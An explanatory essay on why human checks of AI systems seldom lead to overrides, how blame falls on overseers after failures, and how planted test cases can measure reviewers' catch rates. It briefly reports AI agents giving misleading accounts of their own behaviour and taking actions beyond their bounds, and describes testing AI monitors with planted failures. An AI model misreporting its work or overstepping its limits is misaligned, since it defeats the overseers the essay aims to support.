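# Rarely exercised human oversight and the attribution of blame after AI failures

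## What a seldom-used human check is

Many organisations that use AI have a person, the overseer, who can approve, reject, correct or stop what the system does. This arrangement is a human check. An override is a decision by the overseer to reject, change or stop what the system proposes or does, and a check is seldom used if it leads to an override in only a tiny share of cases. Such a check attracts little notice until the system fails, when attention turns to the overseer who could have stepped in.

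Suppose a health insurer uses an AI system to recommend whether to keep paying for a patient's home nursing. A reviewer opens each recommendation and presses "approve" or "reject". In one year she approves 23,000 of them, about a hundred every working day, and rejects none. One of the recommendations ends the nursing of a man who still needs it, and he is badly hurt in a fall. The insurer checks the log and finds the reviewer's name, the time of her approval and no rejections. The log would be the same whether she reviewed carefully and was misled by this one case, clicked through the queue without reading, or had a manager who discouraged rejections.

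Human checks are common in newer AI systems too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps. Of these, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

### Forms of human check

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as the deliberate activity of monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risk. To intervene, an overseer must understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to change it. Checks differ in when they give the overseer a chance to intervene.

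Under approval before action, often called "human in the loop", nothing happens until the overseer agrees. How much the overseer can contribute varies a good deal. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a route planner. If the planner offers one route, the driver can only accept or veto it, which the paper calls trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes, the driver makes the final choice. The insurer's reviewer has only the veto. When she uses it, the case is still undecided, and somebody has to do the work the system was meant to save.

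Monitoring with takeover, or "human on the loop", lets the system act by itself while the overseer watches and steps in when needed. The safety driver in a self-driving test car has this job. Handing control to the person is difficult because the person must already know what is going on. Some systems run too fast for anyone to supervise them in real time. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of a car's fuel injection.

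Review on appeal comes after the decision. Manheim and Homewood class it as remedial, so its value depends on whether anyone can still undo the harm. An appeal could restore the man's nursing but could not undo a fall that had already happened. Unlike the other checks, this review starts only when someone appeals, so the reviewer sees only the cases that people bring. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an appeal procedure by the number of cases it receives, because people may not know about it or may fear that using it will count against them.

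An emergency stop halts the whole system rather than one output. It suits a fault that affects many cases, but it also stops all the correct work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which those institutions can use to assess themselves, calls for a formal "stop-the-line" authority that operators can use without risk of reprisal. An emergency stop may work perfectly even if nobody has used it in five years.

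### Why a check is seldom used

The innocent explanation for a seldom-used human check is that the system seldom errs. The EDPS treats a frequent need for human intervention as a sign of poor design, and advises against putting such a system into production until its makers have dealt with the risks. By that standard, a deployer (the organisation using an AI system) should want few overrides.

Another possibility is that the overseer seldom looks. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience.

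Or the overseer may review a decision, and even disagree with it, but lack the time, information or permission to intervene. In a well-documented case, Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to support. Advisers had the final say. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the end of the scheme, early statistics showed that they overrode the result in just under 1 case in 100. This was mostly because they had no time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The EDPS also cites poor training and a lack of clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

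The Polish advisers did not much trust the algorithm, so automation bias does not easily explain the figure. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, drew on interviews, documents and statistics and found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) later analysed the same scheme in *How Context Matters*. She attributes the way staff used their powers to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology, and argues that earlier research had focused too narrowly on the limits of human thinking. Chiodo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying system design. They sort the failures of human checks into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressure. They class fatigue and automation bias as failures of the person, but place too little time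 to react and too little power to act under the workflow, which the overseer usually did not design.

In practice, it is hard to separate reviewers who did not look from those who could not. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many passed them on without proper review. The EDPS links this to internal targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. These staff were inattentive, but management did much to cause their inattention.

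### Reading the override rate

The override rate is the share of all cases in which the overseer overrides the system. Leaving aside overrides of correct outputs, it is the product of three quantities:

override rate = share of outputs that are faulty × share of faults the overseer notices × share of noticed faults the overseer acts on

If any quantity on the right is small, the result is small, so an investigator cannot tell from the rate alone which quantity was low. The invented figures below describe three offices that each handle 10,000 cases.

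| Office | Faulty outputs | Faults noticed | Overrides | Override rate | Faults let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system seldom errs | 55 | 52 | 50 | 0.5% | 5 |
| The overseer seldom looks | 1,000 | 52 | 50 | 0.5% | 950 |
| The overseer can seldom act | 1,000 | 900 | 50 | 0.5% | 950 |

A manager who sees only the override rate would rank the three offices equally. The first has a good system and a good reviewer. The second and third let the same number of faults through but need different fixes. Training the third office's overseer to be more alert would achieve almost nothing, because that overseer already notices nine faults in ten.

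Real records are less clear-cut than the table, partly because some interventions never appear as overrides. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that Polish advisers also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it, so the official count understated the role of human judgement. An average can also combine careful and cursory reviews. In an example from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a hiring manager carefully weighs one candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another in the same process with a click because of a low automated score. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the legal directory Chambers, it concluded that many employers who automate recruitment were likely making some decisions without meaningful human involvement, and did not realise it.

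The obvious remedy is to compare the override rate with the system's measured error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concludes from this comparison that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing", whatever the process document says. This rule is sound as a warning sign but goes too far as a verdict on a person, because it ignores the number of cases and the operator's freedom to act. If the insurer's system errs once in 20,000 cases, the reviewer let through about one faulty recommendation all year. If it errs once in 100, she let through about 230. Even then, the figures would not show whether she missed the faults or had orders to leave them alone. A high override rate proves little either, since an overseer may be rejecting good outputs. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* therefore asks for reviews of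 individual cases alongside the rates, as well as the reasons for rejections and the time reviewers spend.

### The moral crumple zone

An insurer that skips this work can still close its file by blaming the reviewer. The term for this outcome comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator in this way protects the technology. If the insurer dismisses the reviewer and records a human error, it can go on using the same system at the same pace.

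Elish writes that a person can become a moral crumple zone "accidentally or intentionally". Her account of aircraft autopilots shows how it can happen by accident. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take control. Certification does not cover problems in the interaction between pilot and autopilot, so when one occurs, the pilot is the only component left that can have failed. An investigator who finds no plan to scapegoat anyone has therefore not ruled out a moral crumple zone. Intent is harder to establish, but the incentive is clear. Green (2022), writing on government algorithms, argues that human oversight policies let vendors and agencies shirk accountability for the harm their algorithms do.

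Elish developed the concept of the moral crumple zone from a handful of accidents and the press coverage that followed, mostly American. These cases are good evidence of how blame can shift, but they don't show how often it does. She also notes that some failures produce no moral crumple zone, because the blame falls on the manufacturer. The term can apply even when the operator was at fault. Operators in her own cases made serious mistakes, and she objects to the mismatch between the blame they received and the control they had.

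### Four senses of responsibility

"The reviewer was responsible" can mean at least four things, and arguments after a failure often slide from one to another.

It can mean that she caused the harm. She did, but only in the sense that the nursing would not have ended without her approval. The developers whose model was wrong about the patient and the manager who set the pace of a hundred cases a day also helped cause it. Several people usually contribute to a harm in this way, so showing that someone did settles little about how far that person is to blame.

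It can mean that she is morally to blame, which also requires that she had a fair chance to see the fault and act on it, and had no good excuse for failing to do so. The reason for the missing overrides matters most here. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do so. Somebody in that position can be a cause of the harm without deserving blame for it.

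Legal liability, the duty to pay compensation or face a penalty, depends on the rules of a legal system and can differ from both. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could establish which exposure had caused the illness, but the courts made employers pay in proportion to the exposure. A court could likewise hold the insurer liable for the man's fall without finding that any one person there had behaved badly.

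Last, being accountable means owing an explanation. Elish takes this sense from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called it answerability. Manheim and Homewood point out that meaningful oversight does not ensure accountability, which some laws also require. In the insurer's case, the reviewer should explain what she read before she pressed "approve", her manager should explain why a hundred cases a day seemed reasonable, and the developers should explain what they knew about the system's errors. The reviewer can fully explain her part and still deserve no blame.

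## Finding out whether the overseer could catch a rare failure

The insurer's reviewer deserves blame only if she had a fair chance to catch the fault. An organisation can learn most of what it needs to know about that chance by asking five questions about the check before anything goes wrong.

### Five questions to ask of any check

The order of the questions matters because a "no" to an early one makes the later ones pointless. For example, motivating a reviewer does little good if their screen shows nothing that could reveal a fault.

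An organisation can test whether the overseer sees evidence that is independent of the system. It can collect outputs that later proved wrong and show an experienced colleague exactly what the overseer saw, with no time limit. If the colleague cannot find the faults either, the check could not have worked. The insurer's check would fail if the reviewer saw only an AI-written summary, because a summary that omits the patient's breathing trouble reads as smoothly as a complete one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person "can independently see into the loop". They add that AI agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour.

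Simple arithmetic can show whether the overseer has enough time. Reviewing a hundred cases in an eight-hour day leaves 4.8 minutes for each, without breaks. If reading the nursing notes carefully takes fifteen minutes, the overseer can do it for only 32 cases, and the other 68 get little more than a signature. For a person who must take over a running system, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends timing both how long the person takes to acknowledge the alert and how long it takes to reach competent control. Some operations produce far more than people could read. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and staff review about 50 of them, so even careful reviewers would miss any fault that appears only in the rest.

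A trainer can test whether the overseer knows what a failure looks like by mixing sound outputs with faulty ones of the kind the system really produces, then asking the overseer to pick out the faulty ones and explain what is wrong with them. The explanation matters because an overseer who rejects the right output for the wrong reason was lucky. An overseer who answers "I make sure it looks reasonable" has failed the test.

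A written power to reject outputs is weak evidence that the overseer can stop them, as the Polish job centres showed. Following a few real rejections from start to finish gives better evidence, because it shows who had to agree, how long it took and how the overseer's manager reacted. The overseer has little real authority if rejections need a signature that never comes, or if they count against the person who makes them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that where approval is a formality, the system is more autonomous in practice than the policy states.

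The final test is whether the overseer has a reason to look, which depends on what she would lose by reviewing carefully and what she would lose by missing a fault. A reviewer fails this test if her bonus depends on closing cases and she never hears about the faults she let through. The problem is common with AI agents, because the person who approves each step is often the user, who wants the job finished. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving prompts but stop paying close attention.

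### The ironies of automation

Much of the thinking behind these questions goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. The paper describes designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to replace the operator with automation. The operator keeps whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

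People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. An alarm therefore has to monitor the source, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

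A harder problem is that the organisation installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator. If the computer weighs more factors, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, using the same human judgement that the organisation considered inadequate for the task. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

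Taking over is also difficult because it requires a working picture of what the plant is doing and what it will do next. Operators in control build this picture over time, and Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must act at once on an alarm has no such picture and may also have lost manual skill. The most successful systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

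Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and industrial experience and did not run an experiment. The "impossible task" argument is strongest where the only way to check an answer is to redo the work. Many AI outputs are easier to check than to produce. For example, the insurer's reviewer could look up whether the man still needed help at night without knowing how the model predicted his recovery. Whether the reviewer could catch an error therefore depends largely on what the designers let her see. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and warned that a control system can hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

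### Why people miss rare faults

An overseer with good evidence and enough time may still miss a failure because such failures are rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reviews experiments in which untrained people searched for tools in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed a larger share of the targets when 2% of the pictures contained one than when 50% did, but they also raised fewer false alarms. This is partly because people who rarely see a target want more evidence before they report one.

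People searching for rare targets also give up sooner. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students look for a letter T among similar shapes. One display in ten contained a T. Students who searched longer before answering "absent" did much better. In laboratory studies of this kind, people can miss 40% or more of the targets when a tenth or fewer of the displays contain one.

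The best evidence on professionals comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at one hospital over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during ordinary work. The two settings differed in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But low motivation is an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists did worse when they believed all the cases were real patients awaiting a diagnosis.

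Wolfe reports similar effects among specialists who read cervical smears and among newly trained airport screeners. Peltier and Becker cite a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but they give no matching rate for common targets, so the figure cannot show how much rarity contributed to the misses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research showing that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

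Adding a second or third reviewer may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of those. Majority votes among seven students did worse than one student alone, because if each person is more likely than not to miss a target, a majority is even more likely to miss it. Votes help only when the typical reviewer catches more than half of the faults. A deployer that adds reviewers without measuring this may become more confident in its oversight without catching many more faults.

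These averages also hide large differences between people. Peltier and Becker cite an experiment with 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. An average miss rate therefore cannot show whether a particular overseer could have caught a rare failure.

### From X-ray images to AI output

Visual search research gives good reason to expect that even motivated experts who set their own pace will miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. It does not provide a miss rate for people who review AI output, because their task is different. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, describe screeners who often spend only about six seconds on an image and can use colour as a guide, since standard displays show metal in blue and most explosives in orange. The insurer's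 reviewer has no such guide. She may be looking for a missing sentence, or a conclusion that does not follow from the notes, and she starts from a recommendation she may be inclined to accept.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to her work. In the study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed the automated tests, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two it contained a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but passed the tests. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

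Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the required tests, but often not the check that would have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. In 23 cases participants made only general checks, and in five they produced the revealing evidence but failed to recognise it. Yet they rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. A reviewer's sincere statement that she checked the case and felt sure is therefore poor evidence that the check was adequate.

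Time spent and expertise were more closely related to whether participants resolved a defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people, respectively.

The study also provides weak evidence about how long alertness lasts. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, because those 11 results came from only six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. If it holds, seldom-used checks are less likely to catch silent defects, since the overseer has almost never just seen a visible failure. The experiment was in one respect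 easier than real oversight, because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect.

An overseer can miss a fault even with the questionable action on screen and full power to refuse it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested people who had to approve an agent's actions as it worked. When a prompt showed them an action that overstepped the agent's bounds, they approved it in 96 of 238 cases.

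### Forming a view first

A common recommendation is that the overseer reach an independent judgement before seeing the AI's answer, so that the answer cannot influence it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. They recruited 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, and each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In those last ten cases, the sound and the accompanying picture came from different recordings.

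Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before classifying. The others had to classify first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Classifying first did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block that group scored 52%, against 65% for the other group. Their independent judgements had not become significantly worse, but they abandoned some of the correct ones after seeing the AI's answer.

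Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. After the experiment, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes.

The trial was short and took place in a laboratory, with the blocks always in the same order. It does not show that forming a view first never works, but it does show that independent evidence may not be enough for an overseer who has heard that the system is nearly always right. The 2023 experiment with 27 radiologists supports this conclusion. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before any wrong ones appeared. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced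 readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to notice a failing system, because they can track its results across many patients. Deployers are probably wrong to rely on individual overseers to detect a gradual decline.

### When checking pays the overseer

Suppose an overseer could catch the fault if she looked. Whether she has a reason to look depends on four quantities: the chance p that an output is faulty, the chance h that a check would catch the fault, the loss L that she suffers from a miss, and the cost c of checking. If she considers only her own interests, checking pays when

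p × h × L > c

Suppose a check takes the overseer three minutes and catches 70% of faults, and each missed fault takes her 2,400 minutes, or a forty-hour week, to deal with. If one output in 100 is faulty, a check saves her an expected 0.01 × 0.7 × 2,400 = 16.8 minutes, well above the three it takes. If the system becomes ten times more reliable, so that one output in 1,000 is faulty, a check saves only 1.7 minutes on average, and the same sensible person would stop checking. The break-even point is about one faulty output in 560.

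L is her own loss, which may be far smaller than the harm, since the patient suffers the fall. Her expected loss is smaller still if few misses are traced back to her. If the insurer traces only one in four, it drops from 2,400 minutes to 600. A check can therefore be a waste of her time even when it is well worth making for the patient and the insurer.

In reality the overseer can also choose how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this choice for a worker who checks AI drafts. In its example, a fault takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and a missed fault means 600 minutes lost. The worker should then stop checking only if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. To establish this with 95% confidence, someone would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find no faults, and few overseers have that much evidence when they begin to skim.

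In this model, a worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is, but still checks a little, saves about 12 minutes of working time per task. Counting the effect of the extra faults turns that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked briefs containing nine figures each. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. That result does not transfer directly to people, but the physicians in the heart-sound trial had also started from a reassuring number.

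One response is to raise L, the reviewer's loss from a miss. At one error in 1,000, the insurer's reviewer would have reason to resume checking once a miss lost her about 4,300 minutes. At one in 10,000, the loss would have to be about 43,000 minutes, or 18 working weeks. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this for pay. If an employer rewards only the accuracy of the final output, the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. The paper proposes planting errors at a known rate, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

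Higher stakes change behaviour, within limits. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found in laboratory experiments that unequal rewards made people faster and more accurate at finding rare targets, although prevalence had a stronger influence than reward. A higher penalty can therefore help when an overseer has the evidence, time, knowledge and authority to catch a failure but does not bother to look.

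It does little for an overseer who lacks any of these. If her screen shows nothing that could reveal a fault, h is close to zero and checking is hardly worth her time at any realistic penalty. She can still protect herself by rejecting outputs. Suppose each rejection takes her an hour, because she must settle the case by hand. With L at 2,400 minutes, she should reject any output that she thinks has more than a 2.5% chance of being faulty. If the insurer raises L tenfold, the threshold falls to 0.25%. If the system errs once in 100 cases and she cannot tell which, her safest course is now to reject everything, including 99 sound recommendations for every faulty one. The insurer might mistake the sharp rise in overrides for vigilance.

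A penalty also doesn't give overseers more time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that even motivated supervisors have limited capacity, and gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

A manager needs both the catch rate (the share of faulty outputs that the overseer detects) and the number of sound outputs she rejects to see which effect a penalty has had. If both rise, she may have become more nervous without getting better at telling good outputs from bad.

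It is often easier to reduce c, for instance by placing the relevant nursing note beside each recommendation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with an AI's output when verifying it took less effort. However, in a user study reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy. A deployer that redesigns the reviewer's screen should therefore measure h again rather than rely on the reviewer's impression that the work is easier.

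## Using hidden test cases to keep reviewers alert and measure what they miss

The log of a human check lists the faults the overseer stopped but not the ones she missed, so nobody can calculate her catch rate from it. An organisation can estimate that rate with probes, which are test cases with known errors placed among the real cases. Because probes make faults less rare, they might also weaken the low-prevalence effect and keep the overseer alert. The evidence that probes can measure the catch rate is stronger than the evidence that they keep overseers alert.

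### Threat image projection

Airports have used probes for years. Threat image projection software inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports the threat, the machine reveals that it was a test. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, managers at American airports must check each screener's score every month, and anyone below a secret target percentage must attend remedial training. Many European airports also make low scorers pass an image test before they return to screening.

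The method depends on test images that look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners at a European airport to rate 600 test images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic. Some images contained technical flaws, such as a threat that seemed to pass through another object, and others showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The screeners found fault with 65% of the images that showed a threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed it inside a bag. An earlier study based on interviews and observation had reported that screeners recognise some test images because they look artificial. Screeners probably recognise fewer than 34% at work, since the raters had just spent an hour learning what the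 flaws look like.

Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the test images. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that this probably overstates the share of real threats they would catch, because unrealistic images are generally easier to spot. The researchers still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, since people who do well on test images also do well in the certification exam.

Reviewers of AI output seldom face anything similar. In November 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report by the research organisation Apollo Research, found no published case of an AI company running such a test on its human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Apollo had planted failures in records of AI activity, but only to test the two companies' automated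 monitors. In the UK, the audit guidance in the ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information, but lists them as optional.

### Running probes on AI output

The best probes are copies of real faults that the system produced and someone later found, because invented errors tend to be too easy to spot. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that planted 100 errors in research papers. The first errors were so basic that the test was useless, and making better ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, the testers removed the sentence explaining how the study calculated its main measure. The insurer could similarly delete the patient's breathing trouble from an AI-written summary but leave it in the nursing notes. Before using a probe, the insurer should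 check that an experienced colleague can find the error on the reviewer's screen.

How many probes to use depends on the purpose. If the insurer's five reviewers together handle 10,000 cases a month at 4.8 minutes each, 40 probes would take up about three hours of their time and give a rough measure of the catch rate. Keeping reviewers alert may take far more probes. In the main experiments on this question, probes made up between a sixth and a quarter of all cases. To reach a sixth, the insurer would need 2,000 probes a month, which would occupy one reviewer full time.

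Reviewers should know that probes exist but be unable to tell which cases they are. Each probe needs an ordinary case number, a complete file and a random place in the queue. Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest preparing and checking whole test images in advance. This removes visible flaws but works only if the screener cannot see the actual bag. The insurer's reviewers never meet the patient, so complete test files could work for them too.

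A probe must never take effect, whatever the reviewer decides. The insurer can mark each probe in a field that reviewers cannot see and block the payment system from acting on marked cases. Staff should test this block before adding the first probe. They must also remove probes from the insurer's statistics and from any data used to retrain the model, because the model might otherwise learn from the planted errors. If a probe is an altered copy of a live case, the original still needs a proper review.

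The score should depend on the reviewer's final decision, because a reviewer who notes a problem but still approves the output has not stopped the error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%).

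The insurer should look at results for each probe as well as for each reviewer. Riz à Porta and colleagues did this for threat images by dividing each image's misses by the number of times it had appeared. If almost everyone misses a probe, the screen or the workload is the likely cause, and the insurer should redesign the check. If one reviewer repeatedly misses what colleagues catch, training may help. If reviewers note the error but approve the case anyway, the insurer should find out what happens to people who reject outputs. After any change, it should run new probes to see whether the catch rate has risen.

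Test cases placed directly in the reviewers' queue measure only the reviewers' performance. Apollo proposes planting flaws across all of an AI system's activity and counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the reviewers. If a monitor sends half of the flaws to reviewers, who catch 60% of those, the whole process catches only 30%.

### Estimating how many errors got through

Suppose the team makes 12 correct overrides in a month and catches 24 of its 40 probes, a catch rate of 60%. If the team catches real errors at the same rate, the 12 overrides represent 60% of all the real errors. There were then about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 errors, and eight got through. In general:

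missed errors = correct overrides × (1 − catch rate) ÷ catch rate

Forty probes give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. The 95% interval, a range that allows for chance in the probe results, runs from about 45% to 74%. The table shows what the same 12 overrides would mean at different catch rates.

| Catch rate | Real errors in the month | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 16 | 4 |
| 60% | 20 | 8 |
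| 45% | 27 | 15 |
| 10% | 120 | 108 |

The true uncertainty is somewhat wider than the interval, because luck also affects how many of the month's real errors the team catches. Combining several months reduces this uncertainty. If the team kept up the same results for six months, it would have caught 144 of 240 probes, and the interval would narrow to between 54% and 66%. With 72 overrides in that time, it would have missed an estimated 37 to 62 errors.

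The formula doesn't work for a reviewer with no overrides, like the one whose approval ended the man's nursing, because it gives zero missed errors at any catch rate. It's better to estimate how many errors she could have faced without catching any. If she catches 60% of errors, she would almost certainly have overridden at least one decision in a month with more than about three errors. At a 10% catch rate, she could easily have let more than 20 through. A good probe record can therefore protect a reviewer who has no overrides, because it shows that she does look.

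All of these estimates assume that probes are as hard to spot as real errors. If the team catches 60% of probes but only 30% of real errors, there were 40 real errors and 28 got through, not eight. The insurer can look for a large gap by having someone carefully recheck a random sample of approved cases. In a sample of 500, that person should find about five errors if the team missed 108 in the month, but probably none if it missed eight. A sample this size is too small to confirm the 60% figure, but it could show that the probes are far too easy to spot.

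### Whether probes make people more alert

The most direct evidence comes from four experiments at Michigan State University, published in January 2026 as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In the first, 102 students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and one display in ten contained a T. In one part of the session, the researchers added 50 extra trials to the 250 ordinary ones and showed students where any target was after each extra trial. Some students got the extra trials in a single block, with a T in half of them, while others got them scattered among the ordinary trials, with a T in every one. Students found more of the ordinary targets when the session included either kind of extra trial, and false alarms remained rare.

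The gains were useful but moderate. The share of ordinary targets that students found rose from 68% to 76% in the third experiment and from 69% to 74% in the fourth. Other methods of reducing the low-prevalence effect have often failed. The paper's list of unsuccessful methods includes delaying people's answers, splitting the display in two and showing people which areas they had not yet looked at.

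The second experiment shows the main limitation. In it, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the probes contained each letter. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more students improved at finding it. When every probe contained one letter, they did not improve at finding the other. The third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students and suggests a reason. Students looked first at shapes that resembled the more common probe target, but they did not inspect more shapes overall.

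Probes can also raise false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested them in a simulation of breast screening with students as readers. They compared double screening, in which two people read every image and a third settles disagreements, with an arrangement in which only one person initially read each image and the time saved went to added images that always contained a target. The added images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about them and got feedback on them.

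In the second experiment, which used fuzzy discs that resembled tumours, readers found more of the real targets with the added images. But their false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and they were no better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their experiments were small, with seven pairs of first readers in each, and compared probes with a second reader, so they do not rule out that probes could help an organisation that has only one reviewer per case. But they suggest that an insurer should not expect better judgement if it replaces its second reviewers with probes.

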